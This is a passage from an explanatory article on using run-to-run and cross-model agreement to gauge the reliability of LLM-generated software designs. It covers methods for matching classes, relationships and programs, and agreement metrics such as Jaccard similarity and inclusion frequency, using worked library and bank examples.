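# Agreement across repeated runs and across models as a measure of reliability in LLM-generated software designs

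## What is being compared, and why agreement is used as evidence

Software developers now ask large language models (LLMs), programs that write text in response to requests, for designs as well as code. Repeating a request can produce a different design. *Agreement* is how closely the resulting designs resemble one another. Run-to-run agreement compares one model's outputs when a request is repeated, and cross-model agreement compares different models' outputs for the same request. Measuring either requires only more outputs, whereas a correct design to check them against is rarely available. Researchers disagree about how far agreement can substitute for checking against a correct design.

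### Why a repeated request can give a different design

An LLM builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a less probable token. A *run* is one complete answer, generated independently for a given prompt and settings.

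Early draws in a run affect later ones. Once a run has named a class `Customer`, that name is far more likely to appear in later lines, while a run that started with `AccountHolder` will probably keep using that name. Small differences also add up. Suppose a design involves 20 separate two-way choices, and the model takes the likelier option 95% of the time. Two runs then match on any one choice with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, and on all 20 with probability 0.905²⁰, or about 14%. Real choices depend on one another, so this figure is only an illustration, but it suggests why researchers usually measure how much two designs overlap rather than whether they are identical.

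Lowering the temperature reduces the variation between runs but does not reliably eliminate it. In *Recovering Software Architecture Intent from Historical Work Items using Generative AI*, Storck, Eisenreich and Wagner (2026) ran one pipeline ten times on each of two industrial projects. They set the temperature to 0.01 and fixed the random seed, but the diagrams still had different numbers of boxes and arrows. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that, in data analysis, even a temperature of zero did not guarantee the same results across ten runs.

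### The artefacts

A class diagram shows which classes a system is built from, what data (attributes) and operations (methods) each class has, and how the classes are related. It belongs to UML, the Unified Modeling Language, a standard set of conventions for drawing software. LLMs usually write such diagrams in a text notation, and PlantUML is a common one. Here are three lines of it for a small bank:

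```
Account <|-- SavingsAccount
Customer o-- Account
Account : +withdraw(amount)
```

The symbols follow PlantUML's *Class diagram* page. The first line makes `SavingsAccount` a specialised kind of `Account`. The second means that a customer has accounts, and that an account can exist independently of the customer. The third gives `Account` a public method. The fragment holds six *design elements*, units that a design can contain or lack: three classes, one method and two relationships. Another run might produce `*--` instead of `o--`, which would mean that an account cannot exist without its customer. The two diagrams would have the same classes and differ by only one character, but they would describe the bank differently, and it may not be clear from the requirements which description is correct.

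Architecture diagrams show the larger pieces of a system. Component diagrams, for example, show its main parts and the dependencies among them. Simon Brown's *The C4 model for visualising software architecture* sets out four levels of diagram: system context, containers, components and code. A system context diagram shows the whole system in its surroundings. A container diagram divides the system into units that a team can deploy separately, such as a database, a microservice or a mobile app. To compare these diagrams, researchers often treat them as graphs, with boxes as nodes and arrows as edges. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation*, chose PlantUML for their benchmark partly because a program can parse it into such a graph. Their 68 reference architectures average about 16 components and 12 relations.

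Some design work produces decisions rather than diagrams. In *Using LLMs in Software Design*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 291 design conversations with ChatGPT that developers had shared on GitHub. They sorted the requests into nine categories, including architecture design, data model design and the use of design patterns, and found that developers mostly wanted knowledge or design-related code. Such answers can be lists of decisions, such as using a relational database or putting a queue between two services. Teams often record these decisions and the reasons for them in short documents called architecture decision records. For designs in this form, the elements to compare are the decisions.

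Code is relevant here because many methods for measuring agreement started with it, and because a computer can execute it. *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection* (2025) compared repeated bug fixes by character-level text similarity and by whether the repaired programs gave equivalent outputs on tests. Two fixes can have quite different text but behave identically. Most designs have no behaviour to observe, so they have to be compared by names, structure and meaning.

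### Why designs are hard to score

An *oracle* is a trusted way of telling whether an output is correct. For code, it is usually a test suite, which runs the program and checks its results against the expected ones. A class diagram cannot be run. Li and colleagues say that architecture views have no single executable oracle and no uniquely correct diagram, so they cannot be scored by pass rates as generated code is.

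Software can check whether a design is well-formed, meaning that it follows the rules of the modelling language, but a well-formed design can still leave out large parts of the system. Current LLMs do well on well-formedness. In *Behavioral Augmentation of UML Class Diagrams* (Rouabhia and Hadjadj, 2025), nine models each added methods to a class diagram for a waste-recycling system in ten separate runs, and 84 of the 90 results compiled without a syntax error.

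Part of the difficulty is that real requirements, as *From What to How* (2026) puts it, specify what a system must do without prescribing how. For example, a bank may require that savings accounts earn interest under rules it can change. One designer might put the calculation inside `SavingsAccount`, while another makes a separate `InterestPolicy` class so that the bank can change the rules without touching the accounts. Both designs meet the requirement. Which is better depends on how often the rules change and how many kinds of account will share them, and a requirements document may not include either detail.

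*Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* (2026), a systematic review, found that studies mostly rely on expert judgement to decide whether a diagram captures the intended meaning. Some of these judgements are subjective even for experts. *UML Class Diagram Evaluation and Repair Strategies based on LLMs* (2026) gives two examples, which are whether a model has properly identified classes that the requirements only imply and whether a design needs separate management classes. A common substitute is to score every design against a *reference design*, which is one expert's solution. For *Reliability of Large Language Models for Design Synthesis*, Iftikhar and Rausch (2026) had a doctoral student draw one for each of two systems and a second expert review it. This is a reasonable procedure, but element-by-element scoring against a single reference will mark down a design for including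 an `InterestPolicy` class if the expert did not draw one.

Measuring agreement requires no reference, and the approach has had some success with code. If two programs written to the same specification give different outputs for the same input, and the specification allows only one, at least one program is wrong, even if no one knows which. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure called incoherence, which puts a lower bound on the probability that a generated program is incorrect. On the average task, it identified about two-thirds of the incorrect programs and raised no false alarms. People who work on designs have reason to want a similar measure, but the argument for code depends on each input having only one right output.

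### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory, the branch of statistics that deals with tests and instruments, distinguishes *reliability* from *validity*. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it correctly measures what it is meant to measure. A kitchen scale that adds 500 grams to everything is highly reliable but not valid.

Repeating a measurement cannot expose the scale's fault. Each reading is *x*ᵢ = *t* + *b* + *e*ᵢ, where *t* is the true weight, *b* the constant bias and *e*ᵢ the random error of that reading. The bias cancels in the difference between two readings, *x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ = *e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ. However many readings the cook takes, comparing them gives information only about the random error, and the cook needs a known weight to find the bias. Similarly, if every run omits the same class from a software design, comparing the runs cannot reveal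 the omission.

The standard way to test an instrument's reliability, known as test-retest, is to use it again on the same object under the same conditions. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, applies this to LLMs as agreement across independent runs with the same prompt and parameters. Random sampling, floating-point arithmetic and unannounced model updates can all reduce this agreement. To keep runs independent, Lin advises using separate sessions, so that the model doesn't see its earlier answers, and warns about software layers that store a reply and serve it again. Stored replies would agree perfectly but provide no information about the model's reliability. Lin also distinguishes plain repetition from *parallel forms*, in which the request is reworded without changing its meaning.

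Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which several observers agree when they judge the same thing. When Li and colleagues built their benchmark, for example, three reviewers independently labelled 340 possible faults in the requirements documents, and all three gave the same label in 288 cases. Cross-model agreement is roughly equivalent, with models in place of the reviewers. Both have a familiar weakness, since raters who share a mistaken habit will agree on the mistake.

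Lin's rule is that an unreliable instrument cannot be valid, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) adds that reliability without validity is empty. The second point applies directly to designs. Lin's rule is harder to apply because it assumes a single true value. If a scale gives two different weights for the same bag of flour, at least one is wrong, but if a model puts the interest calculation in different places in two runs, both placements may be right.

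### Four cases

Combining the two properties gives four cases. Suppose ten runs each produce a design for the bank from requirements that allow joint accounts and call for a record of every withdrawal.

| Case | What the ten designs contain |
|---|---|
| Agree and right | All ten make `SavingsAccount` a kind of `Account` |
| Agree and wrong | All ten tie each account to exactly one customer, which rules out joint accounts |
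| Differ and all acceptable | Six calculate interest inside `SavingsAccount`, four in a separate `InterestPolicy` |
| Differ and some wrong | Seven record each withdrawal, three keep no record |

Each case applies to a single element or choice, so one set of diagrams can show all of them. The majority count is ten out of ten for both the sound inheritance and the missing joint accounts, six for the harmless split over interest, and seven for the split in which three designs break a requirement. In this example, the raw count ranks a harmless difference below a harmful one.

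Storck and colleagues saw a harmless difference between runs when a request and its response appeared as one arrow in some and as several in others; their prompts had set no rule for this. The clearest example of agreement on a wrong answer comes from outside software design. *When Stability Fails* (2026) had three LLMs select genes from experimental results by a statistical threshold. The selections were nearly identical from run to run, and the error was visible only by comparison with a reference selection from DESeq2, a statistical analysis program. Some of the LLMs' selections had no genes in common with it.

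The input can also cause an error that repetition will not remove, because every run reads the same input. In one of Storck and colleagues' projects, a container diagram split the backend by developer role, although the system was not deployed that way. The work items given to the model were organised by who did the work, and the model reproduced that division in the architecture.

Researchers dispute how much weight agreement deserves when no ground truth exists. Rouabhia and Hadjadj found that all nine of their models produced certain methods under the same names. They call *consensus*, meaning the elements that most runs or models produce, "a promising proxy for semantic validation" in such cases, but they left semantic correctness to future work. Iftikhar and Rausch report designs that stayed stable over repeated runs but consistently lacked relationships they needed. These positions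 are compatible as stated, because a proxy can be useful and still fail some of the time.

The disagreement is over how often models agree on elements that are wrong. Suppose half of the distinct elements found across a set of runs are right, and 80% of the right ones appear in every run. If 20% of the wrong ones also appear in every run, a unanimous element is right with probability 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 80%. If 60% of the wrong ones do, the probability drops to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30), or about 57%, which is only slightly higher than the 50% for all elements. The calculation excludes omissions such as those Iftikhar and Rausch describe, because an element that appears in no run cannot be counted.

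## Deciding when two designs or two programs match

To count how many runs contain an element, researchers must first decide which elements in different runs are the same, a step they call *matching*. For example, one run may have a class `Member` and another a class `Borrower`, and the count depends on whether both names refer to the same thing. A program usually does most of the matching in a fixed order. It parses each output, sets aside the invalid ones, normalises the names, aligns classes between designs, and then compares the relationships.

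### Five designs for a library

Suppose a library lends copies of books to members, may own several copies of a title, and charges fines for late returns. Model A produces three designs from these requirements, and model B produces two.

| Design | Classes |
|---|---|
| A1 | `Member`, `Book`, `Loan`, `Fine` |
| A2 | `Borrower`, `Book`, `Loan`, `Reservation` |
| A3 | `Member`, `Book`, `Loan`, `Fine` |
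| B1 | `Member`, `Book`, `Loan`, `Copy` |
| B2 | `Member`, `Book`, `Loan`, `BookCopy`, `Fine` |

A simple score for two designs is their Jaccard similarity, the number of classes they share divided by the number that appear in either. The five designs make ten pairs. If only identical names match, the mean over these pairs is 0.56. If `Borrower` also matches `Member` and `BookCopy` matches `Copy`, the mean for the same designs rises to 0.69. Most of the increase comes from `Borrower`, which affects the four pairs that include A2. Matching it alone gives 0.66, while matching only `BookCopy` affects one pair and gives 0.59.

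### Parsing, and what to do with invalid outputs

A parser extracts lists of classes, attributes, methods and relationships from a diagram's text. *NOMAD* (Giannouris and Ananiadou, 2025) does this for PlantUML with regular expressions, which are patterns that match text of a given form. Because a diagram can parse and still be unusable, *Comparing Domain-Model Similarity Metrics Against Human Expert Ratings* (Seibert, 2026) requires that class names be unique, that every attribute belong to exactly one class, and that every relationship join classes that exist in the model.

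LLMs produce diagrams that can't be parsed often enough to affect results. *OODEval* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,250 class diagrams from 29 models released between 2023 and 2025. About 7% of the outputs contained no diagram that a program could extract, and nearly 7% more had syntax errors. *Towards Standardized Evaluation in Automated Domain Modeling* (Seibert, 2026) tested two newer models with two prompting methods and found failure rates from 0 to 25%. The 25% rate was only two diagrams out of eight. It occurred with the method that used a second LLM call to rewrite each draft in the parser's strict grammar, so such a step does not guarantee valid output.

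Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models*, discard outputs with syntax errors. This suits their purpose of merging several outputs into one better diagram, but it can inflate a measure of agreement. Suppose six of ten runs produce the same valid diagram and four produce nothing usable. Agreement is 100% among the valid runs, but only 33% (15 of 45 pairs) if a failed run counts as agreeing with nothing. Discarding failed runs also leaves some models with fewer runs than others. Of the six diagrams that failed to compile in the study by Rouabhia and Hadjadj, two came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and one each from four other models. The simplest remedy is to report the failure rate alongside the agreement among valid runs.

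### Matching names

*Normalisation* removes differences in spelling that carry no meaning. Giannouris and Ananiadou normalise capital letters and plurals, so that `Books` and `book` become the same name. Many programs would also treat `book_copy` and `BookCopy` alike. These rules can cause errors. For example, removing a final "s" would turn a `Sales` department into `Sale`.

The strictest rule matches only names that are identical after normalisation. It misses every synonym, including `Borrower`. It can also match classes wrongly, because two designs can use the same name for different things. B1 has a `Copy` class for the physical volumes, so its `Book` is presumably a title. A1 has no such class, and its `Book` may be the physical volume that a member borrows.

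Edit distance allows for small differences in spelling. The usual version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into the other. *Complex Ontology Matching with Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025), a paper on aligning formal vocabularies, gives `Review` and `Reviewer` as an example of a false match from this method. An alternative in *A Method for Assisting Novices Creating Class Diagrams* (2025) counts the adjacent character pairs that two names share, doubles that number, and divides by the sum of the names' lengths. Here are both calculations for four pairs of names:

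| Names | Same concept? | Edits | Edits ÷ length of longer name | Shared-pair similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Review`, `Reviewer` | No | 2 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| `Loan`, `Book` | No | 3 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| `Copy`, `BookCopy` | Yes | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| `Member`, `Borrower` | Yes | 6 | 0.75 | 0.14 |

No cutoff works for all four pairs of names. Any rule lenient enough to match `Copy` with `BookCopy` also matches `Review` with `Reviewer`. Adjusting for length doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves `Member` and `Borrower` exactly as far apart as `Loan` and `Book`.

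Text embeddings address synonyms more directly. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. Programs compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. `Member` and `Borrower` should be closer than `Loan` and `Book`. False matches typically occur between related but distinct concepts, such as `Loan` and `Reservation`. Matches are typically missed when a name has a special meaning in one project, such as `Item` for a physical copy.

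The cutoff also depends on how the program scales the score. Xiao and colleagues use ½(cosine + 1), so two names whose embeddings are at right angles score 0.5, which looks like moderate similarity. The choice of embedding model matters too. They measured the correlation between their automatic scores and instructors' grades for 940 student designs, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. For the class score, the correlation was 0.40 with the embedding model MiniLM and 0.58 with CodeBERT, a model trained on code as well as text. The correlation for their overall score was 0.59, compared with 0.39 for BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and 0.17 for CodeBERTScore, which compares embeddings over the whole text. Embeddings seem to help most when a program applies them to separate elements.

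Another LLM can also judge whether two elements mean the same thing. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A System Model Generation Benchmark from Natural Language Requirements*, had GPT-4.1 split each system model into small claims, such as that a part has a certain attribute, and then decide whether a reference model supported each one. The best-scoring LLM, Qwen3-32B, reached 62% by this measure but 2.4% by BLEU, which measures text overlap. When the researchers added the modelling language's grammar to the prompt, BLEU for Claude 3 Opus rose from 2.6% to 10.2%, while the share of its claims that the judge accepted fell from 70% to 57%.

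A judge's errors depend partly on its instructions. A lenient judge may accept `Reservation` as a kind of `Loan`, and a strict one may reject a `Fine` class because the other design stores the fine as an attribute of `Loan`. GPT-4.1, the judge in the study by Jin and colleagues, was also one of the 17 models tested, which could have biased the results in its favour. Some evidence suggests that LLM judges are about as reliable as people at a related task, deciding whether software specifications meet stated criteria. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), nine LLM judgements of each case were unanimous 86% of the time. A single judgement agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9% of criteria on average, and two human reviewers agreed on 89.6%.

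People can check the judge's matches if there are not too many. In *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026), an LLM proposed the matches, two of the researchers verified them, and only verified matches counted towards the scores. This removes false matches, but it catches missed ones only if the reviewers also look for pairs the LLM did not propose.

### Aligning whole sets of classes

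Similarity scores for pairs of names do not determine which classes match, since `Member` might resemble two classes in the other design. A common solution is the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, but some of its pairs may make no sense. If A1 and A2 have to pair all their classes, `Fine` ends up with `Reservation` because nothing else is left. Counting every such pair as a match would raise the mean for the library designs to 0.92, and that figure would depend only on how many classes each design has. The program needs a minimum similarity for a match, or a penalty for unmatched classes low enough that leaving a class unmatched sometimes gives a better total.

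Seibert found similar errors in practice. Seibert implemented five matching methods from the literature, ran them on 39 pairs of class diagrams, and compared their scores with ratings from human experts. One method, which uses the Hungarian algorithm, paired `Person` with `CelO`, the class for a whole event-planning system, partly because a formula treated missing attributes as a near-perfect match. It also paired a laboratory's `address` with its `changeCancellationFee`. Another method matched by structure and paired `Player` with `ScoutingAssignment`, although both names appeared in both diagrams. No method's scores agreed closely with the experts' ratings. The highest correlation from any method was 0.42 for classes, 0.65 for attributes and 0.42 for relationships.

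One-to-one alignment also cannot represent a class that another design has split up or absorbed. In one generated diagram, the reference class `TestType` appeared as an attribute, `testGroup`, of the class `Test`. The experts treated the two versions as equivalent, but the method based on exact names and edit distance marked the class as missing.

A score designed for grading against a reference can depend on which of two runs is treated as the reference. The class score of Xiao and colleagues penalises classes that are missing from the candidate and ignores extra ones. B2 therefore loses nothing for its additional `BookCopy` when A1 is the reference, but A1 loses a fifth of the score when B2 is the reference. There is no reason to prefer either run as the reference, so a measure of agreement should give the same result in both directions.

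### Graph edit distance

The methods above align classes first and then compare their connections. *Graph edit distance* compares both together. It treats each diagram as a graph and measures the least editing needed to turn one into the other. *New Techniques for Graph Edit Distance Computation* (2019) lists six permitted operations, which are inserting, deleting or substituting either a node or an edge. Each operation has a penalty, and the distance is the lowest total penalty of any sequence that completes the conversion. The lowest-penalty sequence also aligns the classes, because every class that it keeps or substitutes has a counterpart in the other diagram.

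To see how this works, suppose that in A1 `Loan` has a relationship with each of `Member`, `Book` and `Fine`. In B1, `Loan` has relationships with `Member` and `Copy`, and `Copy` has one with `Book`. Let every insertion, deletion and change of name cost 1. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Choose a counterpart in B1 for each class in A1, or choose to delete the class.
2. Add the cost of the changed names, the deleted classes and any classes in B1 that still need inserting.
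3. Carry A1's relationships over to the chosen counterparts, and add 1 for each relationship that B1 lacks and 1 for each that only B1 has.
4. Repeat for other choices and keep the cheapest.

Three of the possible alignments are worth comparing:

| Alignment of A1 with B1 | Cost of classes | Cost of relationships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Fine` becomes `Copy` | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `Book` becomes `Copy`, with `Fine` deleted and a new `Book` inserted | 3 | 2 | 5 |
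| All shared names stay, with `Fine` deleted and `Copy` inserted | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The lowest-cost alignment turns a fine into a copy of a book, which is absurd. Its cost is lowest because both classes have a relationship with `Loan`, so that relationship survives the change. Forbidding changes between unrelated names would rule it out and leave the second alignment with the lowest total cost. The second alignment is sensible if A1's `Book` means a physical volume. If changing `Book` to `Copy` cost more than 2, the third alignment would have the lowest total cost instead. The person who sets the costs therefore strongly influences which classes correspond. *An Overview of Distance and Similarity Functions for Structured Data* (2020) notes that users have to set these costs in advance.

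Two studies use meaning to improve the alignment. Chen and colleagues base the cost of matching two nodes on the similarity of their embeddings. *BPMN Assistant* (2025), which covers business process diagrams, has an LLM replace equivalent labels with a common symbol before calculating the distance. For example, "Submit Order" and "Send Order" might both become "A". Any mistake the LLM makes in this step affects the distance.

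Calculating the exact distance is also slow. Two ten-class diagrams have 3,628,800 complete one-to-one alignments, not counting those that delete classes. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. An approximate method based on the Hungarian algorithm takes time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes. Chen and colleagues instead stop the search after five seconds, and report that the search usually finds a near-optimal match quickly.

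### Why relationships are harder to match

A relationship can only match if the classes at both ends do. If a program aligns each class correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets both ends right 81% of the time. A single wrong pair can also prevent several relationships from matching. One method that Seibert tested paired `Person` with `CelO` and then could not find a counterpart for the association between `Person` and `PersonRole`. Another method made the opposite mistake and counted a relationship as present whenever both of its classes had matches. It reported a link between `Location` and `Event` in a diagram that had no such link, and its relationship scores were 0.27 too high on average.

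Two designs may connect the same classes with different types of relationship, and the boundary between some of these types is a matter of judgement. In the 53 reference diagrams that Seibert assembled for the benchmark, 355 of the 710 relationships are plain associations, 151 are compositions, 136 are inheritance and only six are aggregations. One design may also have no relationship where the other has one. Giannouris and Ananiadou's system was given requirements in which robots can be of certain types, and it produced an attribute with a fixed list of values where the reference diagram had subclasses. They attribute this to ambiguous wording rather than faulty reasoning, but they still penalised it in their scoring.

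Direction also complicates matching. PlantUML's `Account <|-- SavingsAccount` and `SavingsAccount --|> Account` mean the same thing, so a parser has to record which class is the parent and ignore the order on the page. For a plain association, an arrowhead may express a real decision about which class refers to the other, or it may be a drawing habit. Designs also differ in how many edges they use for one idea. One diagram may join `Member` and `Book` with one "borrows" relationship, while another puts a `Loan` class between them and uses two relationships. A rule that compares edges one by one will find no match, even though both diagrams show who borrowed what.

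Two designs can also differ in their multiplicities, the numbers that state how many objects can take part in a relationship. About 70% of relationship ends in the benchmark have one. Xiao and colleagues give partial credit for each part of a relationship, with weights chosen to fit the instructors' grades. The similarity of the two pairs of classes makes up 62% of the score, the multiplicities 22% and the type 16%. Two runs that disagree over whether a bank account can exist without its customer would therefore lose at most 16% of the score for that relationship.

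### Strict and lenient rules

Giannouris and Ananiadou show how much the choice of matching rule can matter by scoring the same outputs under two rules. Under the strict rule, matching relationships must have the same source class, target class and type. The lenient rule requires only some relationship between the two classes, in either direction. They compared direct prompting of GPT-4o with NOMAD, which divides the task among several LLM calls, on a 21-class diagram of the Northwind sample database. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missing and extra relationships.

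| Method | Strict F1 | Lenient F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| NOMAD | 0.92 | 0.98 |

NOMAD's advantage is 0.40 under the strict rule and 0.10 under the lenient one, so it mostly improved the type or direction of relationships that direct prompting had already found. In another test, adding a checking step to NOMAD with the model DeepSeek V3 raised the strict score from 0.64 to 0.78 but lowered the lenient score from 0.91 to 0.89.

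Other rules fall between the two. The experts whose ratings Seibert used gave half a point for a partial match, such as a correct relationship with the wrong multiplicity. Chen and colleagues scored flowcharts by the word overlap between two relationships. They avoided embeddings for this scoring because their system had used them to build the diagrams, and scoring with the same tool could have favoured that system.

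Strict and lenient scores are both useful for comparing runs. If both are low, the runs connect different classes. If only the strict score is low, they connect the same classes in different ways. The matching rule for each score has to be explicit. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* adds that the diagrams should have a consistent level of detail. A design with every attribute will match poorly with one that shows only classes, whatever the rule.

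### Matching programs

Programs can be compared in the same ways as designs and also by running them. Here are three Python functions that calculate a library fine of 0.25 for each day late:

```
def fine_1(days_late):
    return max(0, days_late) * 0.25

def fine_2(d):
    if d <= 0:
        return 0
    return d * 0.25

def fine_3(days_late):
    return days_late * 0.25
```

The first and third programs have nearly identical text, but the third gives a negative fine for a book returned early. The first and second behave the same way.

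*CodeBLEU* (2020) introduced a score that looks beyond the text. It is a weighted sum of four parts:

CodeBLEU = *α* · BLEU + *β* · BLEU_weight + *γ* · Match_ast + *δ* · Match_df

The first part is ordinary BLEU. The second is BLEU with different weights for different tokens, so that keywords such as `return` can count for more. The third compares the programs' syntax trees, which show how each program is built from nested parts. It measures the share of subtrees in the reference program that also occur in the candidate. As *Out of the BLEU* (2022) explains, this calculation ignores the values at the ends of the branches, so naming a variable `days_late` rather than `d` doesn't change the result.

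The fourth part compares data flow, using a graph in which each variable is a node and an arrow shows that one variable's value comes from another. It renames the variables by order of appearance and calculates the share of the reference's data flows that the candidate also has. *Out of the BLEU* gives syntax trees and data flow a weight of 0.4 each. Even so, `fine_3` would probably score closer to `fine_1` than `fine_2` does, because its text and structure are closer and none of the four parts checks what the functions return.

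Running the programs does check this. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) describes a simple version in which an LLM writes *n* programs and *m* test inputs, every program runs on every input, and programs with identical lists of outputs go into the same group. With inputs of 3 and 10 days, `fine_1`, `fine_2` and `fine_3` all return 0.75 and 2.5, so they form one group. An input of −2 separates `fine_3`, which returns −0.5, from the others. It might also separate `fine_1` from `fine_2`, because Python prints their results as `0.0` and `0` respectively. A program that compares printed text therefore has to normalise numbers, just as one that compares diagrams has to normalise names.

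The groups depend on which inputs are tested, and these should be inputs the specification allows. If the library calls the function only for late books, −2 will never occur and the three functions are equivalent in use. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), which deals with competition programming, had an LLM write several programs to check whether inputs obeyed the problem's rules, and kept an input if at least 75% of them accepted it. The method in *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) repeatedly takes two programs from the largest group and looks for a valid input on which their outputs differ. Finding one proves that the programs are not equivalent, and the method then splits the group. Programs that give equal outputs on a limited set of tests may still differ on other inputs.

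Comparing programs also requires a rule for those that fail. The competition-programming method removes any group that gives an empty output on any test, since programs that crash on the same inputs would otherwise match. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) records errors and exit codes as part of a program's behaviour, and groups programs by the distance between their behaviours. Two programs that differ on one input out of a hundred can then stay in the same group, which is useful when the difference is trivial but can hide a bug that only that input exposes.

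Seibert used behavioural matching to check the software for the study of matching methods. Two LLMs from different families implemented each method from the same written specification, and their programs had to give identical results on all 39 pairs of diagrams. If the results differed, the specification was ambiguous and needed revision. Seibert points out that this test cannot detect a misreading of the original paper that both programs share.

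### Parts of a design that software can check

Some rules about designs can be turned into tests, though the examples here test only whether a design is well formed. Chen and colleagues wrote such rules as logical formulas. A flowchart must have a single starting point from which every other step can be reached, and each decision must have at least two outcomes. A taxonomy, which arranges concepts under broader ones, must have no cycles and a single root, and every other concept must have exactly one parent. For class diagrams, software can similarly check that no class inherits from itself through a chain of parents.

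A few kinds of design can be run and compared by their behaviour. One task that Chen and colleagues studied was to turn a question about a picture of simple objects into a graph of operations, such as selecting objects by colour and counting them. A computer can run the graph on a description of the picture to get an answer. Two graphs with different structures match in behaviour if they produce the same answers for the same pictures.

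Class diagrams cannot be run, but a developer can use examples to test the part that describes data. Giannouris and Ananiadou used fixed rules to produce their reference diagram from the Northwind database, turning tables into classes and links between tables into associations. A developer could apply similar rules in reverse to build a small database from each generated design, then see which records it accepts. For the library, one test could record that two members have borrowed different copies of the same title. B1 can store this as two `Copy` objects that belong to one `Book`. With A1, the result depends on what `Book` means and how many current loans each `Book` can have. A developer could run the same tests on all five designs and group them by the results, much as programs are grouped by their outputs.

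Tests of this kind check what a design can store and which rules it enforces. They cannot check how operations behave until someone writes the code, because a class diagram gives operations names and parameters but no bodies. They also cannot show whether `BookCopy` is a clearer name than `Copy`, or whether a separate `Fine` class will be worth having when the library changes its charges.

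## Calculating run-to-run and cross-model agreement

After matching, the five library designs reduce to a table of ones and zeros, in which `Borrower` counts as `Member` and `BookCopy` as `Copy`.

| Design | `Member` | `Book` | `Loan` | `Fine` | `Copy` | `Reservation` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
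| B2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, use the same layout to measure how much an algorithm's choice of variables changes when the data change slightly. They found at least 15 measures in the literature, and they note that researchers may drift towards whichever one makes their own algorithm look most stable. The same could happen with designs, because some common measures disagree on whether model A or model B is more consistent here.

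### Jaccard similarity over pairs of runs

In symbols, the Jaccard similarity of two designs with element sets *S* and *T* is:

J(*S*, *T*) = |*S* ∩ *T*| / |*S* ∪ *T*|

The usual score for *R* runs is the mean of J over all *R*(*R* − 1)/2 pairs of runs. For example, A1 and A2 share three of the five classes that appear in either, so J for that pair is 0.60.

| Comparison | Similarities | Mean |
|---|---|---|
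| Within model A | 1.00, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Within model B | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Across models | 0.80, 0.80, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.65 |
| All ten pairs | | 0.69 |

The cross-model mean is hard to interpret alone, because part of the difference between the models is ordinary variation between runs. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of LLM answers to health questions, addresses a similar problem when comparing two ways of accessing a model. For each question, it compares the mean similarity across the two access modes with the average of the two within-mode means. It then uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the differences lean consistently in one direction across questions. For the library, the cross-model mean is 0.65 and the within-model average is 0.77, so changing the model lowers the similarity by about 0.12. This difference can't be tested in the same way, because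 the library is only one task.

Mean Jaccard is useful when nobody can list every element a design might have contained, because it ignores elements that both designs lack. Its main weakness is that it weights all elements equally. Omitting `Loan` lowers the score as much as omitting `Reservation`, although a library system without loans would be useless.

Scores can also differ greatly between kinds of element. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) compared ten reports a research system had produced from one request. Over the 45 pairs of reports, the median similarity was about 0.12 for the entities named, just over 0.01 for the web pages cited, and 0.007 for the links between an entity and a citation. A link, like a relationship in a class diagram, matches only if both its ends match, so classes and relationships need separate scores.

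If neither design has any elements of the kind being compared, the formula gives 0/0. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) sets the similarity of two empty sets to 1, while *Challenges of Auditing* excludes such pairs. Suppose eight of ten designs contain no inheritance and the other two each contain one inheritance relationship, but not the same one. The mean pairwise similarity is 0.62 under the first convention and 0 under the second.

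### Inclusion frequency

The inclusion frequency of an element is the share of runs that contain it. If *n* of *R* runs include the element, then:

*f* = *n* / *R*

The frequency is 1.0 for `Member`, `Book` and `Loan`, 0.6 for `Fine`, 0.4 for `Copy` and 0.2 for `Reservation`. Unlike a single overall score, these figures show a reviewer where the designs differ. The designs agree on the basic transaction but differ over fines, reservations and whether physical copies need their own class.

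Frequencies do not show which elements occur together. Suppose half the runs for the bank put interest in `SavingsAccount` and the other half use an `InterestPolicy` class. The frequency of each option is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if half the runs used both and half used neither.

### Entropy over groups of equivalent outputs

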